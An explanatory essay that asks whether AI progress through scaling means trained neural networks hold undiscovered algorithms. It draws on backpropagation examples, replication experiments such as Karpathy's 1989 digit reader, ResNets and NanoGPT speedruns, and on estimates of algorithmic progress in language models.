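# Does AI progress through scaling mean that neural networks contain undiscovered algorithmic breakthroughs?

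## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from examples. Programmers write the code that trains the network, but not the rules the trained network uses to translate a sentence or recognize a face. Nearly every well-known AI system of the past decade contains such a network, including the large language models behind chatbots. Researchers call the field deep learning because these networks have many layers.

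The central training method of deep learning dates from the 1980s, and much of the progress since 2012 came from applying it to larger networks with more data and faster computers. Some people infer that trained networks contain algorithmic breakthroughs that no person has discovered. They reason that if people did not invent the methods a network uses to write an essay or a working program, training must have found them. Others infer that better training methods probably remain to be invented, because the field advanced mainly by buying hardware.

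### One step of training

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. In *Learning sets of filters*, an early paper on backpropagation, a unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

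In MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), the journalist James Somers describes a network that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. The picture measures 100 by 100 pixels, so the bottom layer has 10,000 units, each set to the brightness of one pixel. A few layers of a few thousand units follow. The top layer has two units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog". The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless, and training changes the weights until the correct top unit gives the high number.

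To do this, a computer needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. It then uses backpropagation to compute how a small change in each weight would change the loss.

The smallest possible neural network has a single weight w, and its output is w times the input. Suppose a training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6, and w starts at 1.

1. Run the network forward. The output is 1 × 2 = 2.
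2. Compute the loss. Using the squared error, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16.
3. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to w. Calculus gives 2 × (output − correct output) × input, which is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss.
4. Move w a little way against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.

The network now outputs 3.6, and the loss has fallen from 16 to 5.76. A second step raises the weight to 2.28 and lowers the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring the weight closer and closer to 3. Repeatedly stepping against the slope like this is called gradient descent.

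The "back" in backpropagation only applies when a network has more than one layer. Suppose the input passes through another weight, v, before it reaches w. The computer starts at the output, where the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (−4) = −8 for each unit of output. Multiplying that rate by w gives the rate for the middle value, and multiplying again by the input gives the slope for v. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes the same process in a full-size network, where the chain rule from high-school calculus gives the slopes for the final layer, then for the layer before it, and so on back to the first. One backward pass gives the slope for every weight, so the method is practical even with billions of weights.

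Training can still take a lot of computation, or compute, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single addition or multiplication. The one-weight example needs a handful per step. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion weights, and its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, based on a figure in Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Scaling means using more data, more compute or a larger network while keeping the training method much the same.

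The example also shows the distinction the argument depends on, between the training procedure and the learned procedure. People chose the form of the network, the squared error, the step size and the data, which all belong to the training procedure. If every example in the data triples its input, training drives the weight to 3, and the network then triples numbers that appeared in no example. Tripling is the learned procedure, and nobody typed in the 3. Anyone can read that procedure off a single weight, but with 175 billion weights, a person can know the training procedure perfectly, have every weight in a file, and still not know what the network does with its input. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the researcher Steven Byrnes calls the training procedure the "outer" algorithm and the learned procedure the "inner" algorithm. When a computer learns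 to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm plays the game and the outer algorithm edits the inner one.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Recent advances in AI came from scaling, not from new training procedures.
2. Learned procedures carry out the new abilities.
3. These learned procedures are algorithms, not stored answers.
4. Nobody has identified them.
5. Some of them are new and important enough to be breakthroughs.

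Therefore trained networks contain undiscovered algorithmic breakthroughs.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 to 5 alone, and premise 1 is a reason to believe some of them. If the same training procedure produces a small network that lacks an ability and a large network that has it, no human idea introduced between the two explains the difference, and the natural place to look for an explanation is the large network's weights. If the training procedure also changed, human invention may explain part of the difference. But a network trained with a new procedure could still contain an algorithm that nobody knows, so evidence against premise 1 weakens the case for the conclusion without refuting it.

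Premise 2 looks almost trivial for neural networks, since a learned procedure is whatever a trained network does to turn an input into an output, but it is not trivial for computers in general. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through an enormous number of possible moves. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in the program. Faster hardware made the program stronger without adding any procedures the engineers didn't understand. Progress from hardware therefore supports the argument only if the hardware was used for learning.

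Premise 3 excludes lookup tables, which only have answers for the inputs they store. An algorithm is, roughly, a definite series of steps that works across a range of inputs. Heuristics, which are rules of thumb that work on only some inputs, fall between the two. A network full of heuristics would satisfy premise 2 but not premise 3.

Premise 4 could mean that nobody has worked out which method a particular network uses for a task, or that nobody knows the method at all. An unexamined network that adds numbers by carrying digits would fit only the first reading, because people already know that method. Only the second reading implies an undiscovered algorithm, and that algorithm might still be trivial. The argument therefore also needs premise 5 and a standard for what counts as a breakthrough.

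### Who says that scale did the work

The first premise goes back to Geoffrey Hinton's explanation of why backpropagation fell out of favour. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a celebrated paper on the method in 1986, but by the late 1990s most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on it, believing that it could not make use of many layers. In a 2012 course lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton called this belief largely wrong. He said the computers had been thousands of times too slow and the sets of labelled data hundreds of times too small, which was "a practical limitation not a theoretical one". In his 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, he gave the same explanation, but with computers millions of times too slow and data sets thousands of times too small. Because the figures grew so much between the two accounts,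 they are probably rough impressions, not measurements.

The slides list two further causes, both faults of method. Researchers had initialized the weights "in a stupid way" and had used "the wrong type of non-linearity". According to the lecture, the starting weights were typically too small, so the slopes shrank as the computer worked back through the layers. As in the two-weight example, each layer multiplies the slope by its own weight, and ten multiplications by 0.1 leave one ten-billionth of it. Hinton therefore holds that scale was the main thing missing in 1986, but not that the 1986 procedure would have worked unchanged on a bigger computer.

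Andrej Karpathy, another prominent researcher, comes closer to the bare premise that AI progresses through scaling. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, he writes that Yann LeCun in 1989 would have found the network behind the 2012 leap in image recognition "extremely recognizable" in both its architecture and its training algorithm, and he is inclined to credit computing infrastructure for the progress. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* emphasizes data instead. In the advances it examines, the breakthrough came on average about eighteen years after the key algorithm was proposed, but less than three years after the key data set became available. The essay suggests that the algorithms behind breakthroughs are often latent in the published literature, which is different from being latent in a network's weights.

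Somers put premise 1 most memorably in the 2017 article: "AI today is deep learning, and deep learning is backprop". He qualified this by crediting most of the big leaps to technical improvements that took years of mathematics and engineering. Still, he worried that if one thirty-year-old trick lay behind everything, the field might have got nearly all it could out of it, and progress might plateau. Progress continued, and GPT-3 came out less than three years later. Somers also described neural networks as "thoughtless fuzzy pattern recognizers", which comes close to denying premise 3, so he would have rejected the argument's conclusion.

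The most influential general statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward. *The Bitter Lesson* looks back over seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but then progress levelled off, and more general methods using more computation overtook them. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that can make use of more computation without apparent limit.

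Training procedures can still matter under this argument. Sutton's lesson is about which inventions last, and the methods that won in his examples were often new, such as the statistical models that beat hand-built speech recognizers, or learning by self-play in Go. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" also depends on invention, because it holds that more sophisticated behaviour will emerge from ever larger networks once researchers have found a scalable architecture.

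Yudkowsky and Soares reject premise 1. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they call the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, "a large breakthrough" by a handful of people at Google, and say that current AIs would not exist without it. The measurements do not settle the matter. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, and a few changes to training that help more at larger scale, may explain much of what is counted as algorithmic progress. Premise 1 is defensible if it claims only that scaling produced much of the progress, since nobody in this history shows that it produced all of it.

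### Grown, but by what rules?

Support for premises 2 and 4 is broader. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei writes that developers set the conditions for growth, but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard used the same image in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). He compared developers to a gardener who can grow a tomato plant from seed by watering and weeding, but still has no idea how the plant works.

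In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the readable code, which they describe as machinery for tweaking numbers, from the AI that the tweaking produces. They write that experts spend their time adjusting the machinery and learn many subtle tricks for growing more capable AIs, but know very little about what has grown. When an engineer hears that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI, they say, the engineer takes it as an insult to their knowledge of the growing process and is naturally indignant.

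Even what people know about growing neural networks is mostly which methods work, not why they work. "GLU Variants Improve Transformer" introduced SwiGLU, a small change to a transformer's units that improves performance. The paper offers no explanation for this success and attributes it to "divine benevolence", as Yudkowsky and Soares like to point out. Gwern says, "We don't know how to train NNs". So someone may be able to write a training procedure that works without knowing why it works or what it produced. Premise 4 is only about not knowing what it produced.

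The programmer who writes as kripken (2026) says that people understand a network's goals at the top level and its arithmetic at the bottom, but not "the algorithms in the middle". Knowing the arithmetic reveals little about those algorithms, because enough simple units can in principle carry out any algorithm. But *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, from If Anyone Builds It, grants that researchers have already understood "various tiny parts" of networks, including how one small network does addition. It also holds that AIs work for reasons, and that those reasons are "waiting to be understood".

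That phrase is weaker than the full argument, because reasons need not be breakthroughs, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not say that they are. In If Anyone Builds It's *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they doubt that a short and complete description of a large language model has to exist, since the machinery behind a single behaviour might be spread across a thousand places. Someone can take that possibility seriously without accepting premise 3, let alone premise 5.

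### From stored answers to methods

Gwern gives a compact case for premise 3, using arithmetic as the example. Early in training, memorizing sums is easier than learning to add. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But a data set drawn from the whole internet contains far more arithmetic than that, some of it only implicit in the text. Memorizing it all would take up an enormous part of the network, which training penalizes. After enough examples, the simplest way to predict the sums correctly is to add.

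The same reasoning extends to language. A model that predicts text one character at a time starts at 8 bits of error per character, gets down to around 5 by learning which letters are common, and reaches 3 or 4 once it has learned words and punctuation. Then the gains become tiny. Always getting "he" and "she" right saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern argues that the remaining error comes from everything hard, such as causality and common sense, so a model that predicts as well as a person would need real understanding. Gwern admits to having long found this argument impossible to refute or to believe. It shows what a perfect predictor would need, but not that training will produce one, and Gwern lists ways training might fail, such as a model learning more and more facts without ever finding a method. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples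 in its input, although nobody had designed it to.

Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* gives the fullest statement of premises 2 and 3 together. Furman proposes that deep learning works because training searches for simple algorithms, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. He calls this a hypothesis and bases it on cases in which researchers examined the inner workings of trained networks and found such algorithms. These cases show that training can produce such algorithms, but not whether it usually does.

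None of the sources argues for premise 5, which goes from "an algorithm nobody has read" to "a breakthrough", so the people who put the premises together have to defend it themselves. Gwern does use the word "breakthroughs" for the steps by which a model improves, but he means things like keeping track of who is alive in a story, which are new to the model but have always been known to people. Addition is not a new discovery either. Sutton's view, if anything, counts against the premise. He says that researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture the complexity of the world, and he calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex". On that view, the weights contain endless detail, and someone who decoded them might find very little that fits in a textbook.

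### The second reading

The history of scaling also suggests that much better training procedures could remain undiscovered. If people kept the procedure much the same and relied on hardware for progress, they may have tried only a small part of what is possible. The blog post *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* predicts that networks of the present kind will never beat human brains in every domain, however large they grow, because they need too much data. It says the brain runs a "radically different core learning algorithm" that a handful of scientific papers could set out. When a commenter asked how sure the author was, the author answered "at least 10%".

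The appeal to the brain depends on whether brains use backpropagation, which is an open question in biology. *Brains and backprop* explains that if they do not, evolution found "some other remarkable algorithm" that people have yet to find. If they do, evolution and human researchers arrived at the same solution, and deep learning is already on the right track.

The second reading, like the first, doesn't need premise 1. Byrnes thinks that transformers were a real advance over earlier learning algorithms, and expects algorithms that nobody has invented yet to improve on transformers. Yudkowsky and Soares take the transformer as evidence that another such breakthrough is possible. In both arguments, the evidence for undiscovered training procedures is that people keep discovering new ones. Gwern gives scale far more credit but reaches a similar conclusion, calling GPT-3's design "magnificently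 obsolete" and open to improvement in many ways. And someone who accepts premise 1 could just as easily conclude, as Somers does, that the good ideas have run out.

The first reading concerns procedures that already exist in the weights of trained networks. The second concerns training procedures that nobody has written down and that may not exist anywhere, except perhaps in the brain. Each reading would need different evidence. If researchers found a planning method inside a language model that was new to computer science, this would confirm the first reading but leave open whether backpropagation has a better rival. If someone invented a training procedure that reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute, this would confirm the second reading, even if the resulting networks were only collections of heuristics. The two readings are easy to confuse because "algorithmic progress" usually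 refers to training procedures, while "the algorithm inside the network" refers to a learned one.

A procedure that a network learns can itself be a way of learning, as GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from examples suggests. If someone recovered such a method from the weights, it might serve as a better training procedure. Byrnes allows that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but doubts that this is the right kind of learning for general intelligence. He argues that automated search suits algorithms that are extremely complicated but take little compute to run, such as an image classifier, which must encode a great deal about the shapes and colours of trucks. Learning algorithms are simple in principle but take a lot of compute to run, so he thinks people are better placed to design them. If he is right, the compact, general ideas that most deserve to be called breakthroughs are the ones least likely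 to be in the weights.

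## What bigger computers did for older training methods

If scaling produced the recent advances in AI, an old training method should do much better on a new computer, even without new ideas. Researchers have run several experiments that come close to testing this, either by increasing compute while keeping the method nearly fixed or by changing the method on the same hardware.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

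The best case for the premise is handwritten digit recognition. For years researchers compared digit-recognition methods on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. By 2010 the lowest error rates, 0.39% and 0.40%, came from fairly elaborate methods, one of which trained each layer separately before training the whole network. Plain networks with many layers had a poor reputation. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether such networks really failed or "just need more training time".

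They trained five plain networks by ordinary backpropagation, with two to nine hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and 1.3 to 12.1 million weights. A graphics card ran the backpropagation 40 times faster than a standard processor. The best network had five hidden layers and trained for 114.5 hours, which would have taken about six months without the card. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test images (0.35%). They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported an error rate of 0.31% from combining several plain networks.

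The 2010 network beat the old record by only four images. Even if it correctly classified every image that the old record-holder had, plus four more, two equally accurate systems would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight. The experiment therefore shows that plain backpropagation could match the elaborate methods, which is enough for the premise, but it leaves open whether backpropagation was better.

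The training images are a bigger problem for the premise. Before every pass through the data, the program rotated, stretched and slanted all 60,000 images, and warped them to imitate the uncontrolled movements of hand muscles. The network therefore rarely saw the same image twice, which, according to the paper, is why its 12 million weights did not simply overfit the training set. The warping technique came from a 2003 paper, and its settings relied on human knowledge about digits. The program rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike. All five networks trained on distorted images, so the experiment can't show how well a 1980s procedure would have done with the graphics card alone.

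The 2010 result shows the pattern that the argument relies on. In 2003, a plain network with a single hidden layer of 800 units had an error rate of 0.70%. The 2010 network made half as many errors. Nobody wrote rules telling it how to read the additional digits it got right, so whatever it did differently was in its weights.

### A 1989 network on a 2022 laptop

Karpathy tested the premise more directly in 2022 by rebuilding the digit reader that Yann LeCun and colleagues had described in 1989. The original network had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. After three days of training on a workstation, it misread 102 of 2,007 test images. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the same size. His re-creation misread 82 after training for about 90 seconds on a fanless laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989.

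The extra speed did not improve accuracy by itself. Karpathy trained the original set-up for more passes through the data, and the results did not improve much. He then added modern methods one at a time, and separately tried a larger training set.

| Training procedure and data | Test images misread, of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| 1989 procedure, re-created | 82 |
| with a modern loss function | 87 |
| and a modern optimizer, which sets the size of each weight's steps | 72 |
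| and training images shifted by up to one pixel, with more passes | 43 |
| and dropout, which switches off units at random during training, with a newer non-linearity and more passes | 32 |
| 1989 procedure with 50,000 training images | 54 |
| All the modern methods with 50,000 training images | 24 |

Modern methods alone cut the errors by about 60%, and extra data alone cut them by about a third. The first two changes are small enough to be chance, but the whole drop from 82 errors to 32 is not. The modern methods needed almost four times as much training, so on the 1989 workstation training would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three. A researcher in 1989 could have waited 12 days for that part of the improvement, but didn't know how to get it.

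The largest single drop came from shifting the images. This is a human idea about training, but it works by simulating a larger data set, as the distortions did in 2010. Much of the improvement in both experiments therefore came from a technique that could count as either method or data.

Karpathy also ran out of easy improvements at around 30 errors. He expected further gains to require a larger network, and so a bigger computer, as well as more research on how to train at that size. If he was right, scale would eventually have limited the field anyway, but it was not yet the limit in 1989.

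### Why more layers were not simply for sale

The 2010 digit-reading networks suggest that adding layers doesn't automatically improve results, though people who credit scaling often list "more layers" alongside more data and more compute. The network with nine hidden layers had an error rate of 0.44%, against 0.35% for the one with five. The comparison is loose, because the deeper network's layers were also narrower and the gap is only nine images.

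An older and better understood reason for doubt is the shrinking slopes that Hinton traced to small starting weights. Larger weights alone may not prevent the shrinking, because each layer multiplies the error signal by the slope of its non-linear function as well as by its weight. Many early networks used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 0.25. If the weights are around 1, each layer cuts the signal to a quarter or less. After five layers at most a thousandth is left, and after 20 layers about a trillionth. The weights near the input then barely change, which researchers call the vanishing gradient problem.

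Faster hardware does little to offset shrinking slopes. If each extra layer cuts the slope to a quarter, moving a weight the same distance takes roughly four times as many steps. A computer 40 times as fast would therefore make up for fewer than three extra layers, and one a million times as fast for about ten. Larger weights bring the opposite problem. If each layer multiplies the signal by 1.5, then 56 layers multiply it by about seven billion and training becomes unstable, so the factor has to stay close to 1.

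By 2015 researchers had largely solved this problem by changing the training procedure. They chose starting weights that kept the factor near 1, and they added batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network during training. Networks with tens of layers could then learn, but a second problem appeared. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The 56-layer network had a higher error than the 20-layer one.

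The deeper network was worse even on the images it had trained on, so it was not just memorizing them and failing on new ones. This is odd, because a 56-layer network would do exactly as well as the 20-layer one if 20 of its layers were copied from that network and the other 36 passed their input along unchanged. Training did not find that network or anything as good.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" addresses this problem with shortcut connections, which carry the input x around a group of layers and add it to their output, giving F(x) + x. If the layers have nothing useful to contribute, training only has to push F towards zero, which seems to be easier than learning to copy the input. The shortcuts add no weights and almost no calculation. With them, test error was 8.75% for a 20-layer network, 6.97% for a 56-layer network and 6.43% for a 110-layer network. Without them,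 a 110-layer network had an error above 60%.

The same thing happened on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1.28 million training images. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54%, but lowered the error of the network with shortcuts from 27.88% to 25.03%. Each plain network had the same number of weights as its counterpart with shortcuts and took almost the same amount of computation to run, so this experiment separates the effect of an idea from the effect of hardware better than either of the digit readers.

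Shortcuts let the error signal travel back undiminished, but He and colleagues thought it unlikely that they worked by curing vanishing gradients. Their plain networks, which had no shortcuts, used batch normalization, and when they checked the error signals, these had not vanished. Training the plain networks for three times as long did not help, so more compute had failed to fix a problem that shortcuts fixed. He and colleagues did not know exactly why shortcuts worked. They conjectured that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the cause for later work.

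Deeper networks did not always need more computation. The deepest ImageNet network had 152 layers and used 11.3 billion operations per image, while VGG-19, a leading 19-layer network from the year before, used 19.6 billion. On CIFAR-10, a 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty but made more test errors than the 110-layer one, probably because it was too large for so few images. Greater depth came partly from shortcuts, an invention that developed gradually. Researchers had used versions of them for years, and "highway networks", published earlier in 2015, had shortcuts with adjustable gates.

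### Retraining GPT-2

The most recent evidence comes from people who retrain GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, as cheaply or quickly as they can. In January 2026, Karpathy put the original cost at about $43,000, for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips (quoted in Willison, 2026). He could now train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. This cost about $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years.

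Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of it. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach estimates that the price of computation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024, which leaves a factor of roughly 60 for everything else. For an earlier retraining, which cost $672 in 2024, he attributes a further factor of three to better text and to not repeating the same text many times, and the remaining factor of a little over two to more efficient software. He warns that some of the inputs could be off by a factor of four, partly because OpenAI published little about the original training.

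The NanoGPT speedrun is a competition that compares training methods on the same hardware. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants must use eight H100 chips and may not change the stream of training text. The winner is whoever trains a model fastest to a loss of 3.28 on a sample of web text. The starting point was Karpathy's 2024 re-creation of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, which took 45 minutes to reach that loss.

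By January 2025 the record was three minutes, and the model needed 0.73 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, down from 10 billion for the starting version. Some of the gains came from better settings and newer versions of standard components. Others came from inventions such as Muon, an optimizer that evens out each block of weight changes so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Muon helped cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

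METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas that originated in the competition for 1.6, which multiply to roughly the total. The labels are one person's judgement, made with the help of an AI model, but it is plausible that most of the speed-up came from already published methods that the starting version did not use.

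Some of the changes only make the chips work more efficiently and don't improve the training procedure itself. Gundlach estimates that these changes contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole competition, and that nearly all the rest came from needing fewer operations. He estimates the overall gain since 2019 at about 1.6-fold a year.

Contestants also kept finding new ideas. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the improvements from the second half of 2025 appeared only in the competition's own code. METR (2026) later estimated, partly from interviews with two frequent contestants, that each 1% improvement took very roughly 16 hours of work. The effort per record stayed about the same, although one would expect each gain to be harder than the last.

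Then, in October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a larger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. The new method gives the network hints retrieved from a store of n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens). This does reduce training time, but part of the prediction now comes from something close to a lookup table. Anyone who uses the record to measure how well people can train weights should probably treat this improvement separately.

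It is also unclear how much of this carries over to large models, and Jordan concedes that some of the tricks probably won't. When he applied the October 2024 version to a model with 1.5 billion weights, it matched the largest GPT-2 on one test and cost 2.5 times less than Karpathy's version. The same methods had made training the small model about 3.5 times faster. However, the developers of two much larger Chinese language models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon.

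### Dividing the credit

These cases are enough to reject the simplest form of the first premise, that people kept the old procedure and bought bigger computers. But they can't establish what share of the progress came from scale, because credit can depend on the order in which changes are added. In Karpathy's table, modern methods and extra data together removed 58 errors. Adding the methods first removes 50, and the data then removes 8. Adding the data first removes 28, and the methods then remove 30. The methods' share of the improvement is therefore either 86% or 52%. Residual networks are even harder to assess, because 16 extra layers made results worse without the shortcuts and better with them, which leaves no clear way to divide the gain between depth and shortcuts.

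The GPT-2 records measure how quickly a model can be trained to a fixed level of performance, while the premise is about where new abilities came from. A GPT-2 that trains in 6.7 seconds reaches the same loss as one that trains in 45 minutes, and neither can write a working program. Developers can use the compute saved by a better procedure to train a larger model, in which case both the procedure and the scale contribute to what the larger model can do.

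The cases are also not a fair sample, because a list of records leaves out the ideas that failed. Researchers also mostly rerun experiments that were already famous and that they can afford to repeat. The three-hour GPT-2 run, for example, took about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to the nanochat leaderboard, which is around one seven-thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A better test would be to train an old design at modern scale, as researchers have begun to do by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language processing before them.

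A method can look worthless at small sizes and still become very important later. Among other modern ideas, Karpathy tried a miniature transformer on the 1989 problem. It had about as many weights as LeCun's network but did worse.

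## How much of the progress came from new training methods

One way to divide the credit between several changes is to average each change's contribution over all the orders in which they could be added. For Karpathy's digit reader, this gives modern methods 69% of the credit and extra data 31%. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* does the same for image classification and attributes roughly 45% of the progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

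But an average doesn't show how an invention's value can change with scale. Language model researchers tend instead to measure how much compute an invention saves, which they can calculate separately for each scale.

### Compute-equivalent gain

If an old training procedure reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new one reaches the same level with C/f(C), the new procedure's compute-equivalent gain at C is f(C). A gain of 4 means that the new procedure needs a quarter of the compute. The procedure includes everything except the amount of compute, such as the architecture, the optimizer and the balance between model size and data.

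In the table below, one invention always saves a factor of 4, while the saving from another doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

| Compute with the old procedure (FLOP) | Constant gain | Compute needed | Growing gain | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10²⁰ | 4 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 8 | 1.25 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10²² | 4 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 32 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |

A lab with a small computer should choose the constant gain, and a lab with a big one should choose the growing gain. A growing gain can even start below 1, so that the invention does harm at small scales, as Tom Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

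If a new training procedure's advantage grows with compute, it is also easy to mistake that one invention for a series of inventions. If a lab adopts such a procedure, changes nothing else, and increases its compute tenfold every two years, its advantage over the old procedure more than doubles every two years. Measuring the lab against the old procedure will therefore show steady algorithmic progress, even though the lab has not improved its training procedure since adopting it.

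### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known measurement for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a formula to results from hundreds of models, relating a model's performance to its number of weights, the amount of text it trained on and its date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, and that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

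Compute grew by about seven powers of ten over roughly the same period. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the progress are measured on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold gain from better methods is about 4.3 powers of ten, so methods would account for a little under two-fifths of the combined 11.3. The transformer, with an estimated 7.2-fold gain, supplied about a fifth of the methods' share.

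These figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the transformer's gain runs from 3.3 to 45.7. After an update to the data, the interval for the overall rate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

The economist Parker Whitfill raised a more basic objection. The formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. If labs with small budgets tend to have better methods than labs with large ones, extra compute will look less useful than it is, and the formula will overestimate how much of the improvement over time came from algorithms. If the richest labs have the best methods, the formula will underestimate it. Whitfill argued that true algorithmic progress might be up to nine times slower than the estimate. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch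 AI's newsletter.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different tests on a single scale and estimated about 6-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025, and estimates 16-fold to 60-fold. Ho's own best guess is around 10-fold, but he finds the implications hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10-fold a year its training procedure should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. But the two designs don't look very different.

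### Taking the inventions out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by experiment. They began with ablations, in which a researcher replaces one component of a network with an older version and measures how much more compute the network then needs to reach the same loss. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million weights.

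Most of the compute savings were small. The SwiGLU activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding the order of the tokens by 1.44, and the AdamW optimizer by 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent with momentum. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the values inside the network before each block of calculation instead of after it. Different schedules for shrinking the step size during training changed the result by less than 5%.

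Even these figures overstate the total, because the components interact. When Gundlach and colleagues returned four components to roughly their 2017 versions, the separate savings multiplied to 3.55x, but the combined saving was only 1.33x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run far worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit that engine, so this test would exaggerate how much of a century of progress came from better engines.

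Switching from the older LSTM to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Some inventions were too hard to test on small networks, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They used factors of about 2 for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, about 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of only about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

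### LSTMs against transformers

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds in a range of sizes to see how the difference between them changes with scale. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights, and the largest transformer had 29 million.

No model can reduce the loss to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. After subtracting 1.9 for this unavoidable part, they found that the remaining loss fell as a power of compute:

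remaining loss = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Halving the remaining loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM and 1,700 times as much for the transformer. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 18.

In the experiments, the transformer's efficiency gain grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the remaining loss fell from 3.4 to 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute that researchers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

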